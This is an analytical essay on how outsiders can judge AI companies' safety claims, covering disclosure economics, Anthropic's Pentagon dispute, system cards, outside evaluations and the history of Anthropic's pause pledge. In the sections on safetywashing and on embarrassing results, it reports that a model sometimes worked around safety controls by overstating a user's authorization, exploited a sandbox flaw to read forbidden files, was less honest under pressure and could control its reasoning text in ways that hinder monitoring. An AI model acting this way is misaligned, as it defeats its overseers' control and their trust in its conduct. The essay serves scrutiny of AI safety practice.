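Companies below 20 all stay silent, and outsiders value each of them at 10. A company at 19 would net only 9 after paying to publish, so it stays silent even though it is nearly twice as safe as outsiders think. The threshold is always twice the cost of publishing. At a cost of 30, even a company at 59 stays silent, so silence is only weak evidence that a company is unsafe.

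For AI companies, the main drawback of publishing is probably what others can do with the information, rather than the labor of writing it up. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, a full description of a safeguard can help people get around it, and rivals can learn from the results. These risks differ by subject, so silence about a model's scores on a public coding test deserves more suspicion than silence about the particulars of a weapons test. They also give a company with bad results a respectable excuse for saying nothing, unless somebody it trusts with the details can confirm that the secrecy is necessary.

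Ronald Dye's 1985 explanation is that outsiders may not know whether the company has any evidence to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has run a given test, and a company that hasn't run it cannot prove that. A silent company may have a bad result or no result at all. Outsiders therefore give silent companies a middling value, which is more than a company with a bad result would get by disclosing it. On the 0 to 100 scale, every tested company below about 41 stays silent. If outsiders are 90% sure that the company ran the test, the threshold falls to about 24, and at 99% to about 9.

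Knowing that a test took place is therefore valuable, even without knowing the result. If a company promises in advance to run a named test by a certain date, and an outside evaluator confirms that it did, outsiders can no longer attribute the company's silence to having nothing to report. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model in 2025. Outsiders could not tell from the delay alone whether the company had bad results, unfinished ones or just a slow approval process.

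Audiences may also fail to infer bad news from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with people playing a game for cash. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for being accurate, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, so a guesser who hears nothing should guess 1.

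Senders reported good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders decided how much to withhold based on how they expected guessers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. The experiments tested strangers playing for small sums rather than regulators or investors, who may be warier. But Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust "in the absence of repeated feedback", and readers of AI companies' documents get little feedback, since they seldom learn what a company left out.

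A minority of trusting readers is enough to keep some companies silent. If a quarter of the audience values silent companies at 50, the rest reason correctly, and companies care about the average opinion, every company worth less than 20 stays silent. A disclosure cost of 10 produces the same threshold.

The discussion so far has assumed that every audience wants a high score. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) examines senders who don't know what their audience wants. AI companies often have this problem, because a strong result on a hacking test may attract a customer and alarm a regulator. A company that can't tell which reaction will matter more may prefer to say nothing, even if the result is neither good nor bad. The paper also cites evidence that the highest-rated restaurants don't post their hygiene grades, while those somewhat below them do so to stand out from worse ones.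 A reader who always took silence as a sign of a bad result would be wrong about the highest-rated restaurants, and could be wrong about an AI company whose reputation is already secure.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a customer rather than drop two restrictions on the use of its models, in one of the few expensive tests of a safety promise so far. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on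 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The contract under negotiation was worth $200 million, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of its share offering.

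Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

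How strongly Anthropic's refusal indicates sincerity depends on how much the company expected to lose when it refused. It could expect to lose the contract, but it may not have expected to lose billions, since Reuters describes the designation as unprecedented. But Anthropic kept its restrictions for months after the scale of the losses had become clear. By then, though, giving in would have damaged the trust of any staff and customers who had sided with the company.

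A company that didn't care about autonomous weapons might still have refused to protect a reputation for caution that helps it hire and sell. That seems less likely, but it's possible. If half of the companies that care about these limits would have refused, and one in ten of those that don't, a reader who started at 50% should now be about 83% confident that the company cares. The refusal also supports Anthropic's factual claim that AI is not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons. That is an awkward thing for a seller of AI to tell a military customer, and Anthropic lost business rather than act as though it were false.

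Outsiders can infer much less about the companies that did not refuse. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) noted that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, but the timing doesn't show what limits OpenAI asked for or got. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. With a penalty that severe, perhaps only 10% of sincere companies would refuse, and 1% of insincere ones. Another refusal would then be strong evidence of sincerity, but accepting the terms would lower the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to 48%.

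Critics object that Anthropic defended a narrow line. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the two restrictions leave the company free to help with AI-assisted targeting. The Washington Post had reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, told Krishan that the safeguards cover types of use, not outcomes, so a deadly mistake by Claude could fall within the rules. The index still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+, though its reviewers criticised the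 company's "questionable military engagements".

This criticism narrows what Anthropic was refusing, but doesn't make the refusal less sincere. The company had already loosened its restrictions to allow more military work, and then refused to loosen them further. Anyone can see whether Anthropic signs a contract that permits autonomous weapons. But if its chief executive doesn't know what the military did with Claude in a particular strike, as Amodei's answer suggests, the company may not be able to tell whether a customer has broken the restrictions it fought to keep.

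The episode is also a poor guide to whether Anthropic would keep promises when it stood to lose something other than a customer. In the same month as the refusal, the company rewrote its safety framework so that some safeguards it had promised unconditionally now depend on what rivals do. The contract restrictions were specific, the Pentagon demanded a yes or no by a fixed date, and keeping the restrictions did not stop Anthropic from building its next model. Keeping a promise to stop development would risk its place among the leading AI companies, which it might value more than any contract. The refusal makes it more likely that Anthropic would turn down another customer over a clearly written restriction. It is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop training a model while its competitors carried on, and almost no evidence of whether its risk ratings are accurate.

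## Model cards and system cards as factual claims

To judge whether a company's risk ratings are accurate, an outsider has to look at the evidence behind them. Companies publish most of this evidence in model cards and system cards. These documents combine measurements with conclusions that depend heavily on the company's judgment, although they look like scientific reports.

### From two pages to two hundred

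*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record to accompany every model, covering its intended uses, its training data and its accuracy for different groups of people. At the time, developers were selling models whose faults came to light only after people had started using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The paper included two sample cards, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Anyone with the model and some labelled photographs could have checked that card's accuracy figures.

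The proposal already let companies keep "proprietary training techniques" secret. Mitchell and colleagues hoped companies would write cards voluntarily because customers would use them to compare models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) offers some support for this. It analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of intended uses, and companies now also test for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted customers can use it directly. About 16 pages of the card cover tests related to chemical and biological weapons, while 40 cover general abilities such as coding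 and office work. A card's length is therefore a poor guide to how closely the company examined the dangers.

### Results, inferences and judgments

A card's section on dangerous abilities usually contains three kinds of claim, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Claim | Example from the Mythos 5.1 card | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Test result** | The model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. | Whether a rerun gives the same score, given the questions and the same version of the model. |
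| **Inference** | The model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. | Whether the results support this, if the company explains which results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. |
| **Judgment that a risk is acceptable** | With safeguards, the risk from known weapons is low enough to release the model. | Whether the company followed its own procedure. How much risk is worth taking is partly a question of values. |

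Even test results can be hard to check. Anthropic ran several of its weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards and is not available to customers. Scores also depend on details of the testing software. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. That is probably right, but if so, readers should also ignore gaps of that size between different companies' models.

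The conclusion a company draws from the evidence depends on where it puts the burden of proof. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. A company that must rule out a danger will treat ambiguous evidence as a reason for stronger safeguards, while one that waits for proof of danger will not. Anthropic takes the cautious approach to known weapons, treating its models as having crossed the threshold even though it finds this hard to establish.

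A model that crosses a threshold may still pose an acceptable risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, but that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Google DeepMind (2025) also includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its risk assessment, alongside its analysis of what a model can do.

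*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) divides these claims more finely, for example separating claims that safeguards are adequate from claims about the remaining risk. Checking some of them requires evidence that companies rarely share. For example, outsiders might need the reward model, which scores answers during training, to check a comparison between a trained model and its base model, but companies almost never release reward models. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, similarly argues that cards have become the way companies answer to the public for a model, even though outsiders can't see most of the evidence that matters to the decision.

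### How Anthropic reached one conclusion

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it.

| Element | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| **Threshold** | With the model, a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. |
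| **Tests** | Experts planned catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Five biologists, paired with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two automated tests covered the modeling and design of biological sequences. |
| **Elicitation** | In the tests with people, participants generally used an earlier helpful-only version with extended thinking, web search and research tools. |
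| **Margin** | A 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and another gave it a 0. |
| **Uncertainty** | Anthropic holds the judgment "with some uncertainty" and restricted access to some biology capabilities anyway. |

The expert ratings support the conclusion. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and they thought the model rarely produced new ideas.

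The crop disease exercise is less reassuring. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that, in this scenario, the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. But five teams is a small sample, and these specialists were not necessarily the world leaders that the threshold refers to.

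The elicitation is also a problem. Anthropic concludes that the model falls short partly because of its poor technical calibration, meaning that it is often confident when it shouldn't be. But Anthropic acknowledges that such flaws may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version the experts used. If so, the ratings understate what the final model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, and the model falls short by a smaller margin than it appears to.

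The account of the expert ratings includes no rule connecting them to the conclusion. Anthropic does not explain how many experts would have to give the model a 4, or how long each expert worked with it. The crop disease exercise also had no comparison team working without the model. Participants estimated the model's contribution themselves, and seven out of nine thought the task would have been impossible without it.

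Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a similar complaint about the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders cited in that card estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Until Anthropic answers that, readers can't tell whether it would have reached a different conclusion about a more dangerous model.

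The same difficulty arises with a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy for current models and measures their effect on simulated people. These objections are reasonable, but the second would apply equally to a low score, and it isn't clear that Anthropic would have called a low score inconclusive too.

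### What reviewers have found

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, companies should give human scores for comparison, describe how they elicited the model's abilities, and state in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. The standard covers how tests are reported, so a company could score well by clearly describing a bad test.

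Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most tests independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Together, the reports partly met 16 of the 23 requirements, but no single report came close to that on any test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google at most 5 of 19. None of the companies specified concretely what would have shown its conclusions to be wrong.

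Some of the omissions could have misled readers. OpenAI ran the virology test in an easier format, with one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. When the test's developer, SecureBio, ran both models in the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model outperformed experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), concluded that the model did not reach any of the company's capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. That may have been correct, since answering questions about viruses is much easier than making one. But scores below the experts' would have been a straightforward reason to rule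 out the danger, and the model did not score below them, so Google needed another argument for its conclusion.

These reports were among the most detailed available. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared seven companies and found that DeepSeek had reported no tests of its R1 model for biological or chemical risks.

Transparency across the industry seems to have declined since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from training data and water use to risk tests. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year and OpenAI lost 14.

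Part of the fall may come from changes to the index itself, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues also found that companies tend to publish results of risk tests without enough detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data.

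When anyone can download and modify a model, its card may describe a version that few people use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist covering whether developers repeated their safety tests after changing a model and how much effort it would take to bypass its safeguards.

### Late and missing cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a short card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". The full report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June, about three months after the launch and too late to help early customers decide whether to use the model.

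Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete report "once per model family". An expert worried that it might then publish no separate results for versions adapted to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. Around the same time, OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". A company that decides for itself which releases are minor can use the label to avoid an inconvenient report, even though it makes sense to spend less effort on minor releases.

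By 2026 the main American companies were publishing cards for their flagship models. Anthropic says it publishes one with each release, and OpenAI published its safety overview on the day it released Astra. Even xAI, which had tied for last place in the transparency index, issued a card in April. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google published a *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also wrote a separate report on dangerous capabilities, so someone who reads only a model card may miss the most relevant evidence.

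Companies also revise cards after publishing them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected several mistakes two days later, including figures that named the wrong model. OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment tests and added the new results to an appendix 19 days after the release. Both companies listed the changes publicly, so outsiders can see whether a claim changed when the evidence did.

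### Who sets the terms of outside tests

In 2026 some critics in the AI safety community accused companies of controlling the scope of outside tests and how the results were framed. A company usually decides what access testers get and may have a say in what they publish. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself.

The card for Mythos 5.2, for example, includes a summary of an outside evaluation of the model's research abilities. METR (2026) disclosed that it had done the evaluation under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The testers could send requests to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and had some information from the company. They thought the model was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

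METR made these observations in September, before it finished a broader assessment based on much more internal information. Mowshowitz reports that in the later assessment, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2. Mowshowitz strongly objected to the company's conclusion that the model had not crossed it, though an estimate this close to the threshold is consistent with either conclusion.

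The two evaluations addressed different questions, and the result of the first sounds far more reassuring. This supports the critics' point that whoever sets the scope can influence readers' impressions, even if every sentence is true. But Anthropic gave METR the access it needed for the broader assessment, and METR published an awkward number days before the model's card came out.

A company's right to edit testers' summaries matters most when a summary contains no criticism. If the company can ask testers to remove an unwelcome finding, the lack of criticism is weaker evidence that they found nothing to criticize, although testers can refuse to approve the edited summary. Critics have proposed that testers turn down any work whose scope the company sets unless they can disclose that restriction. METR's note about its independence partly meets this proposal, because readers can see what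 the testers had access to and who could change their text.

### Two kinds of safetywashing

A company can also mislead readers by choosing what to count as safety. The LessWrong post *Safetywashing* proposed its title as a term for making a company or project look more helpful to AI safety than it is. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which the post illustrates with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. The post's AI example is a company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

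Safetywashed work can be useful, but it is poor evidence that a company cares about safety if the company would have done it anyway. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That is a real safety improvement, but business customers would want it even if they didn't care about catastrophic risk.

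Richard Ren and colleagues gave "safetywashing" a second meaning in a 2024 study. They used standard benchmarks to calculate a general ability score for dozens of language models, then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability, so a company could build a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety without doing any safety work. Other safety scores showed no such pattern, and some got worse as ability rose, since more capable models tend to know more that would be useful for making weapons.

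Readers can apply the same check to a 2026 card by looking for safety results that did not improve with ability. Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor on most capability tests, but it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor. On factual questions, it gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often. A company that published only the number of correct answers could have presented this as an improvement in honesty.

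### Reasons for leaving things out

Security is the best reason for leaving things out of a card. Publishing details of a weapons test can be dangerous, and test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. But these concerns justify much less secrecy than companies practise. Reed and colleagues point out that one sample question, redacted if necessary, would show readers what a test measures without giving the rest away. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Security also can't explain why Google left out human scores that were available elsewhere.

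Companies can reasonably withhold, as trade secrets, the exact prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model, but they could still disclose how many attempts the model had and how many hours the testers spent. Wan and colleagues suspect incentives matter more than trade secrets. The five large developers they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all landed in the middle of the index. The researchers think such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

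Companies can also argue that the science is too immature for fixed pass marks. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design viral DNA that evades gene synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the design would work. If it had promised to act on that score, it would have committed itself to a bad measure. But readers need to know more about a method when it is unreliable, and a company can publish a provisional pass mark and explain any later change. McCaslin and colleagues add that testers often work under intense time pressure. This accounts for some of the gaps, though the companies choose their own release dates.

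### Results that embarrass the publisher

Unflattering results are some of the best evidence that a card tracks the truth. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In rare cases during internal use, the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorized. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to read files it should not have had access to.

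Google also reported near misses. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on average than human experts at machine learning research, but that its best attempts at two tasks beat the experts' best solutions. Google also began testing the model's hacking abilities more often and sped up work on safeguards, although the model had not reached the threshold.

Bad news about a model's character should count for more than bad news about its power. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, whereas few customers want a model that is more willing to assert things it knows to be false. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is a mixed case. The rating drew attention to the model's abilities, but OpenAI had a reason to avoid it because its framework called for stronger protections at that level. The system card also gave critics material to use against the model. Park used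 it to report, in *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, that Astra's internal reasoning is much harder to read than its predecessor's, an unwelcome admission about a model with that rating.

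## What makes a policy a commitment: Anthropic's pledge to pause

Unlike a system card, a safety framework is mostly about models the company has not built yet, so outsiders can't check it against test results and have to judge how firmly the company has bound itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has the longest history of any such framework. The 2023 version included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, which started a long argument about whether it had broken a promise.

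### Predictions, intentions, commitments and promises

A company can mean several different things when it writes "we will." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the text in effect in early December, contains examples of most of them.

| Kind of statement | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Anthropic "broadly expect[s]" to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. | It turns out to be wrong. The company misjudged, but broke no promise. |
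| **Statement of intent** | Anthropic will "strive to advance" its recommendations for the whole industry. | The company never meant it, or changes its mind without telling anyone. |
| **Conditional commitment** | If all rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will match them or delay. | The condition holds and the company does not act. |
| **Unconditional commitment** | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. | The company does not do it, whatever the reason. |
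| **Promise that others rely on** | No special wording. A researcher might take a job because the company says it would pause. | The company leaves people worse off for having believed it. |

A company's statement of intent can become a promise if the company knows that people are making plans around it and lets them. When one person makes a promise to another, normally only the recipient can cancel it. A published policy has no single recipient who could do that, and Anthropic's board can amend the RSP without asking anyone who relied on it.

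Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues that a company that can rewrite the conditions for pausing has not committed to pausing at all. That goes a little too far. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it can't drop a requirement in secret without breaking its own rules. In practice, "we commit to X" means that the company will either do X or announce that it no longer intends to. Such a commitment holds as long as

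cost of keeping it < cost of publicly changing it

Suppose publicly retreating from a safety commitment would cost Anthropic $500 million in lost trust. The company would then keep a promise to build a $100 million safeguard, but it would drop a promise to pause if the pause cost $5 billion. The cost of retreating rises if staff and outsiders treat commitments as sacred, and falls each time the company amends one without much trouble.

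### From the first policy to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched increasingly dangerous models with increasingly strict safeguards. Models at the time were at ASL-2. Zvi quotes the central clause, which was in bold on the second page: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

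The escape clause was narrow at first. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

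With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a review of its first year under the policy. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The new version allowed six months between rounds instead of three. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had encouraged rushed testing. This was an early case of the company missing a requirement and then relaxing it, though the delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible.

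The policy had its first serious test on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with little training make biological weapons. It therefore switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it had not established that the model needed them. Critics pointed to two changes Anthropic had made to the policy shortly before the release.

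In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would show ASL-4 was close. It dropped this promise in version 2.1 of the policy, seven weeks before the release. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. The summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds after each safeguard upgrade. When a reporter asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the company had a rigorous process for changing it. Anthropic later added that it had defined the next capability thresholds, which was true, but it had not published the tests for approaching ASL-4.

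Version 2.2, which came eight days before the release, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by one of a few capable employees. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the old standard. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has acknowledged that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had.

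Anthropic built the safeguards it had promised and applied them in a doubtful case, but it also trimmed requirements that it might have struggled to meet. One would expect both if the commitments were binding only until they became too burdensome.

### Version 3.0 and after

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the next thresholds. One of these, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the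 threshold.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped version 2.2's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

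| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** (September 2023) | To pause or delay whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. | An "extreme emergency". |
| **2.0 to 2.2** (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. | A dangerous rival passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. |
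| **3.0** (February 2026) | To delay if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant rival has strong safety measures that it can't yet match. | In other cases, no promise to pause. |
| **3.1 to 3.4** (April to July 2026) | The same, with a reminder that it may choose to pause in other cases. | The same. |

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, but it only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, and does not promise to adopt that alone. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

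Two kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost pledge. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will openly grade itself against them and try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. In April it reported that it had launched a set of ambitious security projects and finished an internal study of data retention. Launching projects is not much of an achievement, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

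A harder goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards. It had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February the company had only "moderate confidence" of success, and that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. That month it also added a goal to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

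Anthropic now uses Risk Reports to address dangers it can't eliminate. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway, the report must compare Anthropic with those rivals and list what the company has done to alert the public and promote regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. An unacceptable risk is now supposed to lead to a frank report, rather than stop development as it was under the old policy. GovAI doubts that such a report would cause as much alarm as a company breaking its own pledge by deploying a model.

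Anthropic revised the text four more times by July, tightening some provisions and loosening others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 reduced the guaranteed audience for unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also specified that the threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up the work but other factors keep overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

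### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The charge against Anthropic has four premises: that Anthropic wrote that it would pause, that its staff told outsiders the pledge was binding, that people relied on what they were told, and that Anthropic then withdrew the pledge.

People agree on the pledge's wording but disagree about how binding it was. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi quotes, thinks no version of the policy made clear how to read a "commitment" in a document that the company expected to amend. GovAI's researchers point out that the broader escape clause made every commitment conditional in principle. But Anthropic rewrote the rule rather than using that clause. It had always had the power to amend the policy, though this was not among the listed exceptions. It did not announce that a reckless rival had crossed a threshold, and by its own account the situation it feared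 had not arisen.

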